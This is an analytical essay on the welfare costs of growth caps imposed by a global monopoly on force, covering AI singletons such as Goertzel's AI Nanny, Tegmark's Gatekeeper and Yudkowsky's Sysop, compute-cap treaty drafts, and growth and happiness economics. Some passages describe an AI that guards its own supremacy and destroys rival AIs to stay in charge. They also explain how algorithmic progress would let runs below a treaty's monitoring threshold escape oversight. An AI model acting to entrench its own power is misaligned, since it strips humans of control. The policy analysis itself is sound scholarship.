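# The long-run welfare costs of capping growth to protect a global monopoly on force

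## Why a protective monopoly might cap growth

A growth cap is an enforced limit on computing power, wealth or technological capability. It may limit the level people can reach or how fast they approach it. The export controls that the United States and its allies place on AI chips are a modest existing example. Philosophers and AI researchers are interested in far larger caps. If one authority, human or artificial, held a worldwide monopoly on force, it might restrict everyone's growth to prevent dangerous rivals from arising. People would be safer from some catastrophes, but they would also be poorer, and probably sicker and more ignorant, than they might have been, possibly for as long as the species lasts.

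### The singleton

Such an authority is usually called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He lists among its powers the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

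A democratic world republic would fit this definition, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Even a moral code could qualify if it spread to everyone and its followers enforced it on one another. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify while independent space colonies lay within reach. According to Bostrom, any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and one state using a decisive technological lead to harm the rest. But a singleton can also turn out badly, and no outside power would be left to correct it.

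Bostrom adds that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantees security or performs some other minimal task of government. A singleton is minimal if it uses its power only to prevent catastrophes and rivals. Most people would find this version easiest to live with, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with growth caps, because a limit on wealth or computing power affects nearly every part of life.

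*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises an example of a protective monopoly that caps growth, from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" is a superintelligent AI built to stop anyone from making a second one, and to interfere no more than that task requires. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere in this future, and people merge with machines. But preventing a second superintelligence also leaves technological progress "forever stymied".

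### The AI Nanny and the sysop

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a guardian in more detail in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be an artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason across all fields as people do, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to online and physical surveillance systems all over the world, and to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. It would also control a huge number of robots, and would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals.

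Several of those goals restrain the Nanny itself. It has strong inhibitions against altering its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It must listen to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misread its instructions, and it must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Under the remaining goals, it must help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, housing and computers, and it must block any new technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.

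The mandate to abolish disease conflicts with the mandate to block threatening technologies. Goertzel lists synthetic biology among the technologies that could get out of control, and much of future medicine presumably depends on it. His sketch contains no rule for ranking the two mandates, so an AI Nanny could support medicine generously or restrict it severely, depending on how broadly it interpreted "threaten".

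In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) distinguishes an AI nanny that prevents the Singularity forever from one that delays it until humanity understands how to bring it about well. By the Singularity he means, roughly, the upheaval that would follow the creation of dramatically superhuman intelligence. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, also mentions a delay that ends once certain conditions hold.

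Goertzel argues for a temporary Nanny, partly on the premise that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. He acknowledges that even a temporary Nanny has a drawback. If researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180. He answers that people would not be dying in the meantime and would be having "a pretty good time". That answer depends on how well the Nanny deals with disease and scarcity, and a broad cap on technology would put that in doubt.

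The delay might also not help. According to LessWrong's entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a safe superintelligence. If so, most of the work would have to be done before the delay that was meant to allow time for it. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin tries to avoid this problem with a weaker system, a worldwide AI police force that has plenty of data and surveillance but no general intelligence.

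An older proposal offers protection without a cap on growth. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) suggested that a friendly superintelligence might become a "Sysop", a single underlying operating system for the Solar System. He reasoned that in a world of many independent superintelligences, one would sooner or later turn out to be an aggressor. The Sysop would let people do as they pleased with the matter they controlled until they tried to harm someone. A person who began turning that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for example, would get an "illegal operation" error. In his sketch, everyone alive could claim an equal share of the Solar System.

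So one can imagine a guardian powerful enough to forbid harmful acts without capping growth. Yudkowsky has since moved from this idea to calling for a global ban on superintelligence, which is a cap on technology. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who heard him present the idea around 2001, traces the change.

### From protection to a cap

Why would a monopoly that cares only about security interfere with growth at all? The argument runs as follows.

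1. The monopoly can protect the world only while it stays ahead of every possible rival in capability.
2. Rivals can turn wealth and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems) into capability.
3. A rival that grows may therefore close the gap.
4. So the monopoly limits growth.

Bostrom says that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. Philip Goetz extends this idea in a LessWrong comment. He supposes that if intelligences followed a natural distribution, a sysop (the AI in charge) would use about 20% to 50% of the accessible universe's computing matter. But because it must stay in charge, it would probably destroy any AI that reached the tier below it, and so end up with about 70% to 90%. These are guesses, but they illustrate how the wish to remain secure could by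 itself concentrate resources.

People dispute the argument, starting with its first premise. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) denies that any single agent could keep a stable hold even on a limited sphere of influence. If so, a cap would provide no lasting protection. Some singletons also might not need a lead. For example, the self-enforcing moral code in Bostrom's essay would hold because people could monitor one another and would find it in their interest to comply.

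The claim that wealth converts into capability is better supported. Turchin thinks that only a project's size, measured in money, minds and coordination, could guarantee dominance through AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) observes that a government would have strong reasons to stop a company from rapidly amassing industrial might, since the company could convert it into military power. But conversion takes time, and a monopoly with worldwide surveillance might well detect it. Some forms of wealth, such as hospitals and houses, also pose no threat, so the claim is much more convincing for compute than for income per person.

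Whether a growing rival closes the gap depends on how fast the monopoly is growing. A rival that starts with a hundredth of the monopoly's capability and grows at 10% a year will catch up in about 61 years if the monopoly grows at 2%, but never if the monopoly also grows at 10%. Goertzel's Nanny is close to the worst case, because its designers forbid it to raise its own intelligence quickly and its mandate lasts two centuries. Turchin is more pessimistic and says that any decisive advantage would be temporary, perhaps ending within a year. He gives no calculation, though, and is describing the period before the leader has imposed worldwide control.

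A leader might instead keep its lead by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make economies grow faster as they get larger, so that a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output would pull ever further ahead. It tentatively concludes that this would work only if the leader made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, and such an effort is itself a kind of cap on growth.

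A rival may also be dangerous without matching the monopoly's power. Goertzel also assumes that, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. A monopoly might then keep a hundredfold lead for ever and still face a few people with the means to kill millions. Much depends on whether defence can keep up with attack at the limit of technology, which Yudkowsky thought could go either way. Slowing rivals would protect the monopoly's relative lead, but if the danger lies in some absolute level of destructive power, the monopoly needs a ceiling on what anyone can do, however far ahead it is.

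Someone could accept all the premises and still reject the conclusion, because a cap is only one tool. The Next Web (2019) lists four ways of stabilising civilisation that Bostrom has considered: restricting technological development, changing the mix of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. A monopoly with good enough policing could allow growth and intervene only against weapons. The case for a cap is strongest where dangerous work looks like ordinary research or where a single lapse in policing would be fatal.

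### What the cap limits, and whom

The monopoly could cap compute, technology or wealth. If the feared rival is an AI, a cap on compute targets the danger most directly, and it affects farming or house-building only by limiting what AI would have done for them. A cap on technology forbids particular capabilities, as the Gatekeeper does, and how much welfare it sacrifices depends on how many harmless uses rely on the forbidden knowledge. A cap on wealth is the least targeted. Because money can buy almost any capability, the cap covers unforeseen dangers, but it also rules out everything else the money would have bought.

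Whom the cap binds matters just as much. If it binds everyone, including the monopoly, nobody makes the discoveries it rules out. If it binds everyone except the monopoly, research can continue in one place, and how much the rest of humanity loses depends on whether the monopoly shares the results. The monopoly could distribute a medicine while withholding the laboratory technique behind it, but it would have to be willing to, and rivals might learn something from each product it released. Export controls on AI chips are a small present-day example of a limit that binds only rivals, and Forethought notes that a country that blocks such sales lowers its own output too.

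### The catastrophe on the other side of the scale

Advocates of caps usually think losses of this size would be worth bearing to prevent an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The exact definition matters a good deal for caps. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the candidate definitions. Humanity must die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, so a definition based on extinction has to specify that it is premature. The end of *Homo sapiens* would also be much less of a loss if we had successors with minds like ours. More importantly, a definition based on extinction omits outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a permanent global tyranny, or a war whose survivors never rise above subsistence.

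Greaves therefore considers broader definitions, in terms of lost value, lost expected value or lost potential. She suggests that the last two are equivalent on the best interpretation of "potential". If an existential catastrophe must actually destroy a large part of the future's value, nobody can be sure at the time whether a seemingly permanent regime qualifies, because it may yet fall. A definition based on expected value can be applied without waiting to see whether the regime lasts.

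The same reasoning applies to a growth cap. Suppose a cap is equally likely to end or to last forever, and that it forfeits nine-tenths of the future's value if it lasts forever and nothing if it ends. It reduces the future's expected value by 45% on the day it takes effect. Such a cap might be an existential catastrophe on the broader definitions, though not on one that mentions only extinction. A monopoly that imposed it to save humanity's potential would be putting that potential at risk.

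The question is whether a cap reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by enough to outweigh the growth it prevents. Answering it requires defining the cap, valuing the losses, identifying who bears them, estimating how much risk the cap removes, judging how long the cap would last, and then comparing the losses with the reduction in risk. Three sample caps, ranging from withholding advanced AI to freezing incomes, illustrate each step with numbers.

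## Defining the cap and the growth it prevents

A growth cap could be anything from a rule against training very large AI systems to a ban on any increase in wealth. How much it reduces welfare depends on what it limits, where it sets the limit, who it applies to, how long it lasts and what it exempts.

Each of these choices can greatly change the welfare cost. A compute limit at a hundred times today's largest training run does no harm until someone wants to exceed it, whereas a limit at a hundredth of that run stops work already under way. A cap on the rate of growth delays prosperity, while a cap on the level of prosperity rules some of it out for as long as the cap lasts. A worldwide limit that the authority divides into national chip quotas may harm a poor country more than a rich one. An exemption for medical AI helps a great deal if developers can build such AI without the general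 systems that the cap forbids, but very little otherwise.

Anyone assessing a cap also has to estimate what would have happened without it. This is the hardest part, because the growth a cap prevents doesn't appear in any statistics.

### Three sample caps

The AI-only cap withholds advanced AI, so income per person grows 2% a year instead of 10%. The zero-growth cap holds income per person at today's level. The tenfold ceiling lets income per person grow 10% a year until it reaches ten times today's level, after about 24 years, and then holds it there. The table shows income per person as a multiple of today's.

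| Years from now | No cap | AI-only cap | Zero-growth cap | Tenfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.7 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 7.2 | 1 | 10 |

Both growth rates are only illustrative. They come from the economist Charles Jones, who uses them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. The United States has averaged roughly 2% growth over the past 150 years. The 10% is a deliberately generous assumption, which Jones says he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

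The later entries in the "no cap" column are hard to take literally. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 per person a year, and a century of 10% growth would raise it to some $550 million. Readers who doubt that AI will bring growth anywhere near this fast can compare the zero-growth cap with ordinary 2% growth instead. After 50 years, people under the cap would have 37% of the income they would have had with 2% growth, compared with less than 1% of what they would have had with 10% growth.

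For the first century, the tenfold ceiling is much more generous than the AI-only cap. But growth under the AI-only cap continues at 2% a year without end, so after about 116 years people under that cap would be richer. Which cap is worse therefore depends partly on how much weight the distant future gets.

### Proposals for a compute cap

The detailed proposals drafted so far resemble the AI-only cap. They limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, that a developer may use to train an AI system. An early example is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation. It also notes a dispute about whether a threshold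 should count only the compute used for a system's initial training or also the compute used to improve and run it afterwards.

Two more recent drafts have nearly the same limits. One is If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Both drafts contain these rules:

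- Nobody may train a system with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Developers must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor it.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing system further.
- Owners must keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

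The ceiling is below the training compute that developers had already used when these drafts appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and If Anyone Builds It counts between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, however, so the loss from a cap of this kind would mostly be future AI rather than existing models.

The drafts differ more in their exemptions. Yudkowsky and Soares would let a 15-member council approve larger runs by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. In MIRI's draft, a technical body could authorise special runs, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

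With such exemptions, a real compute cap could reduce growth by less than the AI-only cap would. If narrow systems supplied a quarter of the extra growth that Jones attributes to AI, income would grow 4% a year, and after 50 years it would be 7.1 times today's rather than 2.7 times. It is uncertain whether narrow systems can contribute that much, because much of research is deciding what to try next, which seems to require general ability.

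Neither draft has an end date, but both provide for a review every three years. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades" and think five years might not be enough. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. At Jones's growth rates, 30 years of the AI-only cap would leave people with about a tenth of the income they would otherwise have had.

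Both drafts authorise sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber and military attacks on anyone who tries to build a superintelligence. Neither would create a singleton, because each depends on states continuing to agree. A singleton could adopt the same thresholds and keep them without anyone's consent.

### Why a narrow cap tends to widen

A limit on FLOP holds back AI only while algorithms don't improve. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, and the usual estimate, published by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed within a fixed limit for ten years would end up with 3^10, or about 59,000, times as much effective compute, meaning the compute that the original algorithms would have needed to do as well.

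To cancel this out, the authority would have to lower the 10^24 limit to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at full capacity could perform that many operations in 18 minutes, and a home computer with a tenth of one H100's power could do it in about two days. At that limit, the authority would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

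Estimates of the speed of progress vary a lot, and small differences compound. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that raw compute for the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, but says that the best models have improved as if compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Dividing the second rate by the first leaves a factor of about 6.7 a year for everything except raw compute. The table compares that rate and the usual estimate with a slower rate chosen for illustration.

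| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain in effective compute over ten years | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 58 times | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 59,000 times | 4.2 |
| 6.7 times | 170 million times | 2.4 |

The last column matters because nobody monitors runs below 10^22 FLOP under either draft. At the usual rate of progress, developers could do in secret after about four years what the treaty forbids outright on its first day in force. The drafters allowed for some progress by setting the ceiling below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous, but nobody knows how large that margin is.

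The rate is difficult to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older one's capability with less compute than any model before them, and fits a line through at least three such models. Another method is to hold compute roughly constant and measure how much capability improves. Both methods use data from a period when compute budgets were rising fast, which would not happen under a cap.

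The figure of 59,000 could be far too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may result from growing compute. Some innovations save more compute in larger models, so when budgets rise about fourfold every year, these innovations appear to improve over time even though only the models' size has changed. A compute limit would hold down model size and might therefore slow algorithmic progress considerably.

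There are also reasons to expect faster progress. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer architecture behind modern language models cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equal to about two years of normal progress. They also worry that someone will find an approach other than deep learning that needs much less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems may soon automate algorithmic research, because that research is largely standard engineering. An authority that believes one failure would be fatal has to prepare for fast progress, even if it considers slow progress more likely.

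Both drafts restrict research as well as compute. The list of restricted research in If Anyone Builds It covers better training methods, training that runs on scattered or consumer machines, AI paradigms other than machine learning, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. To check compliance, the treaty's international agency could interview researchers who had worked on these subjects, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments would have to assist it. The draft estimates the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000.

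Scher and colleagues hope that the damage outside AI will be negligible. They may well be right about algorithms, but this seems less likely for chips. They acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and the same manufacturing advances go into phones, cars and the computers scientists use to model climate or molecules. A cap that began as a limit on a few enormous training runs would then slow the improvement of computers in general. The AI-only cap rests on the assumption that the rest of the economy keeps growing at 2%, but part of that growth comes from better computers.

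### How lost compute becomes lost growth

Economists generally trace long-run growth to new ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. An idea production function describes how fast ideas arrive. The version in Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, comes down to this:

new ideas per year = R × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort, and φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive, and harder if it is negative because researchers have already found the easy ones. Income per person rises in proportion to A.

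Dividing both sides by A shows that ideas grow at the rate R / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator gets larger as knowledge accumulates, so the same research effort yields slower and slower growth. Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep growing too:

growth rate of ideas = growth rate of research effort / (1 − φ)

This is why Jones says that going from 2% to 10% would require research effort to grow at least five times as fast.

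The equation also implies that a cap can do two kinds of damage. If the cap halves research effort once and then lets effort grow at the old rate, income growth slows for a while and recovers, but income stays permanently below its old path, at half the level if φ is 0. If the cap stops research effort from growing at all, income growth fades towards zero.

Compute enters the equation through R. Jones divides research into tasks that machines perform and tasks that people perform. He assumes the tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of another. Suppose machines did nine-tenths of a project instantly, but people still had to do the last tenth at their usual speed. The project would go ten times faster, and extra compute would not speed it up further. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, a bottleneck economists call Baumol's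 cost disease.

As machines take over more tasks, scientists can concentrate on the ones that remain. In the long run this gives:

growth rate of ideas = (growth in the number of scientists + θ / (1 − σ)) / (1 − φ)

In this formula, θ (theta) is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another, and is below 1 when the tasks are complements.

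To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose the number of scientists grows 1% a year, σ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, ideas and income grow at 2%. If AI raises that share to 7%, they grow at 10%. If a cap stops research automation entirely, growth falls to about 0.7%.

Given that last figure, the AI-only cap may overstate growth without advanced AI. Jones points out that automation has been going on for 150 years, through engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, while American growth has stayed near 2%. One explanation, which he calls pessimistic but possible, is that each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing down, and that AI will do the same. AI would then never raise growth to 10%, but withholding it would still be costly. If growth dropped from 2% to 1% for 50 years, income would end up 39% lower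 than if growth had stayed at 2%.

How much growth a compute limit prevents also depends on how far automation has gone. While people still perform many essential research tasks, the limit might prevent almost no growth, because scientists are the scarce input and another data centre adds little. If machines could perform every research task, R would consist entirely of machines, and a growing economy could keep buying more of them. Jones shows that growth could then explode if, for example, φ is positive. A fixed limit on compute would stop R from growing, and with φ below 1 growth would slow year after year, so the limit might prevent most of the growth to come.

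### Forecasts of AI-driven growth

Forecasters disagree mainly about how long people will remain a bottleneck. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is near the bottom of the range. It estimates that AI will affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average. Together these give a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. The method counts savings on work that people already do and leaves out any acceleration of research, so it is a better guide to the first years of a cap than to its long-run cost.

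In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a figure near the top of the range of estimates. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. While machines and people are complements, the economy cannot keep growing just by adding machines. It can once machines fully replace people, because a society can accumulate chips and robots in a way that it cannot accumulate human brains. They suggest that growth could then rise towards the pace at which computing power has historically accumulated, about 20–30% a year. They assume that energy, cooling and other inputs will keep up, a large assumption at such speeds.

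Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a similar feedback loop into its GATE model (2025). In GATE, investors buy compute, the compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute. Growth in such models can far exceed anything on record, but it depends heavily on how much compute is needed to automate the last and hardest tasks, an amount nobody has observed.

The cost of a cap depends more on the growth forecast than on almost anything in the cap's design. Suppose the AI-only cap lasts ten years. On Acemoglu's estimate, productivity at the end would be less than 1% lower than without the cap. On Jones's assumption of 10% growth, income would be 53% lower. It would be 80% lower with 20% growth and 91% lower with 30%.

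The historical record supports the lower forecasts, at least for the first decade or two. Jones observes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Computers have spread everywhere, but their prices have fallen so fast that their share of national income has shrunk, as one would expect if they complement other inputs. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and notes that it has already raised productivity in software by about 25%. But software is an unusually favourable case, because programmers can test and distribute their work almost instantly. New drugs and power stations go through slower stages that AI may not shorten much.

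History is a weaker guide if AI can eventually take over every task, since no earlier technology could do that. The high growth forecasts are for this case, which is also the one that most worries advocates of a cap. Jones argues that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same futures in which it raises living standards most. It would therefore be a mistake to combine a high growth forecast with a low estimate of danger, or the reverse, without a specific reason to expect one without the other.

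## Putting a value on lost prosperity

After 50 years, people under the AI-only cap would have about 2% of the income they could have had without it. Their welfare would fall by less than their income, because people buy food and shelter before less urgent things, so each extra dollar tends to improve their lives less. Valuing a cap means deciding how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks, how much weight later years deserve, and how extra consumption compares with being alive at all.

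### From consumption to welfare

Economists usually handle this with a utility function, a formula that turns a year's consumption into a year's welfare. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones uses the standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and γ (gamma), the curvature of utility, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of an extra dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists replace it with u(c) = ū + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare.

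When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so welfare can never exceed ū, whereas logarithmic utility has no upper limit. Suppose γ is 2 and today's average American consumption counts as 1. With Jones's calibration, ū is then 7, so a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times, and it approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. The tenfold ceiling would therefore still allow nine-tenths of the yearly welfare that growth could add.

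The constant ū also represents how good it is to be alive. Jones sets the welfare of being dead at zero and chooses ū to match what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That figure is typical for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times average consumption of $40,000.

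With γ at 2, a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of welfare, and doubling that year's income adds half a unit. Doubling income for 12 years therefore adds as much welfare as one extra year of life at today's income. The equivalent is about 9 years with γ at 1 and 16 years with γ at 3.

The calibration fits an average American but works badly for much poorer people. With γ at 3, welfare falls to zero at about $11,000 of consumption a year, which would mean that billions of people have lives not worth living. Because the formula fails at a quarter of American consumption, its results at a hundred times that level also deserve some suspicion.

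### How much compensation a cap would require

One can express a cap's cost as the factor by which everyone's consumption would have to rise, now and in every later year, to make up for it. The method goes back to Robert Lucas. In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, he compares two policies by finding the percentage increase in consumption that would make a person under the worse policy as well off as under the better one.

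The calculation needs a discount rate, which sets how much less welfare counts for each year it is delayed. Jones's baseline rate is 2% a year. At that rate, welfare 35 years from now counts about half as much as welfare today, and welfare a century from now counts about a seventh as much.

Take a permanent zero-growth cap, compare it with ordinary 2% growth, and let γ be 2.

1. Without the cap, consumption after t years is e^(0.02t), so that year's welfare is ū − e^(−0.02t). Discounting at 2% and adding up all future years gives ū/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 50ū − 25.
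2. With the cap, consumption stays at 1. If compensation multiplies it by k, each year's welfare is ū − 1/k, and the discounted total is 50ū − 50/k.
3. The two totals are equal when 50/k = 25, so k = 2.

People under the cap would need twice their consumption, forever, to be as well off as they would have been with 2% growth. The value of being alive does not affect this comparison, because it is the same in both cases.

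For any growth rate g without the cap, growth rate h under it, and discount rate r, the same steps give:

k = [(r + (γ−1)g) / (r + (γ−1)h)]^(1/(γ−1))

With logarithmic utility this becomes k = e^((g−h)/r). The tenfold ceiling requires separate sums for the years before and after income reaches the limit. The table applies these formulas to permanent versions of the three sample caps.

| Cap, and growth without it | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
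|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-growth cap, against 2% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Zero-growth cap, against 10% | 148 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| AI-only cap, against 10% | 55 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Tenfold ceiling, against 10% | 23 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

The choice of γ matters only moderately if the alternative to the zero-growth cap is 2% growth, but enormously if it is 10% growth. In the 10% case, an average American would have to consume about $5.9 million a year in total to make up for the cap with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but only $133,000 with γ = 3.

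These are very large costs by the standards of economic policy. Lucas calculates that removing all fluctuations in American consumption around its trend since the Second World War would be worth about 0.05% of consumption. Under the same assumption of logarithmic utility, compensation for losing 2% growth is more than 3,000 times as large. According to *The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth* (2003), Lucas's 1987 calculation already implied that changes in growth could have substantial welfare effects.

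A cap with a large compensation factor can still leave most of people's welfare intact. With γ at 2, people would give up five-sixths of their consumption for ever to have 10% growth instead of the zero-growth cap. But with Jones's value for ū, the cap lowers their total welfare by only about 12%, because most of the value of a year comes from being alive at an ordinary income. The 12% figure is the relevant one for comparing a cap with extinction, since extinction also takes away the value of being alive.

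Ending a cap early may also reduce the welfare loss only modestly when γ is high. Suppose the AI-only cap lasts 30 years, after which income grows 10% a year from its lower base and never catches up. The compensation factor falls from 55 to about 6 with logarithmic utility, but only from 3.0 to 2.4 with γ at 2, and from 1.9 to 1.8 with γ at 3. With a high γ, growth matters most in the first decades, while people are still poor enough to benefit much from it.

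### Does income keep raising wellbeing?

The formulas assume that people live better as they get richer. The economist Richard Easterlin questioned this in 1974, using survey data on happiness. According to *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025), richer people and nations are happier at any given time, but happiness does not trend upward as incomes grow. Easterlin's first series over time covered only the United States. Later work extends the claim to as many as 123 countries, according to a review with the same main title (O'Connor, 2026). Nigeria's GDP per head, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet its average life satisfaction fell.

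Easterlin's main explanation is that people judge their incomes against other people's and against what they are used to. If everyone gets richer together, nobody gains relative to others, and the new standard soon seems normal. If this explanation were complete, a worldwide cap on growth would reduce happiness very little, because it would limit everyone's income together.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, reject the Easterlin paradox. They compared 131 countries in the 2006 Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible to the best possible. Average wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of GDP per head, and the relationship did not flatten among rich countries. Where GDP per head was twice as high, wellbeing was higher by about 0.29 standard deviations of the answers within countries. They also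 re-examined Japan, often cited as an example of growth without happiness, and found that the survey's questions had changed several times. After adjusting for these changes and for unemployment, they found that Japanese life satisfaction had risen with income, but the slope against log GDP per head was 0.24, compared with 0.42 across countries.

Supporters of the paradox answer that much of the opposing evidence reflects booms and recessions. Happiness falls in a slump and recovers afterwards, which creates a correlation with GDP even if neither the boom nor the recovery has a lasting effect. O'Connor therefore recommends comparing long-run trends across countries. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations between 1946-2019*, used 118 series of at least 20 years from 48 nations and still found a considerable correlation between changes in GDP per head and changes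 in happiness. O'Connor objects that studying one nation at a time mostly captures short-run movements.

The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. O'Connor reports that, even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Over that century, the extra growth would multiply income by only 2.7. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026), a study of 109 countries, found that people with 2.7 times as much income placed themselves about 0.66 points higher on a ladder numbered 0 to 10, before controlling for anything else. The sceptics' largest estimate therefore links income to happiness at least as strongly as the comparison between richer and poorer people today. Their smaller estimates imply a weaker link, and noisy data on long-run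 trends make it hard to rule out either a useful effect or no effect.

The 109-country study offers some support for Easterlin's explanation. In an analysis that included both income and income rank, a person's rank within their country predicted wellbeing and absolute income did not. However, that analysis also controlled for national differences such as health spending and urbanisation. Without those controls, absolute income did predict wellbeing. Growth helps pay for better hospitals, so the controls probably remove part of the benefit that a cap would forfeit.

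### Moods, gambles and the value of gamma

Surveys like Gallup's ask people to evaluate their lives. Another approach is to ask how they feel from moment to moment. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 responses from Americans about the previous day and concluded that emotional wellbeing stops rising at an income of around $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) found instead that wellbeing rose as steeply with income above $80,000 as below it.

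The two sides then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Their phones had prompted them, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Among the least happy 15% or so at each income level, it rose up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, while among the happiest 30% it rose faster above that point. Kahneman and Deaton had missed the rise at higher incomes because most people already gave the most positive answers their questions allowed.

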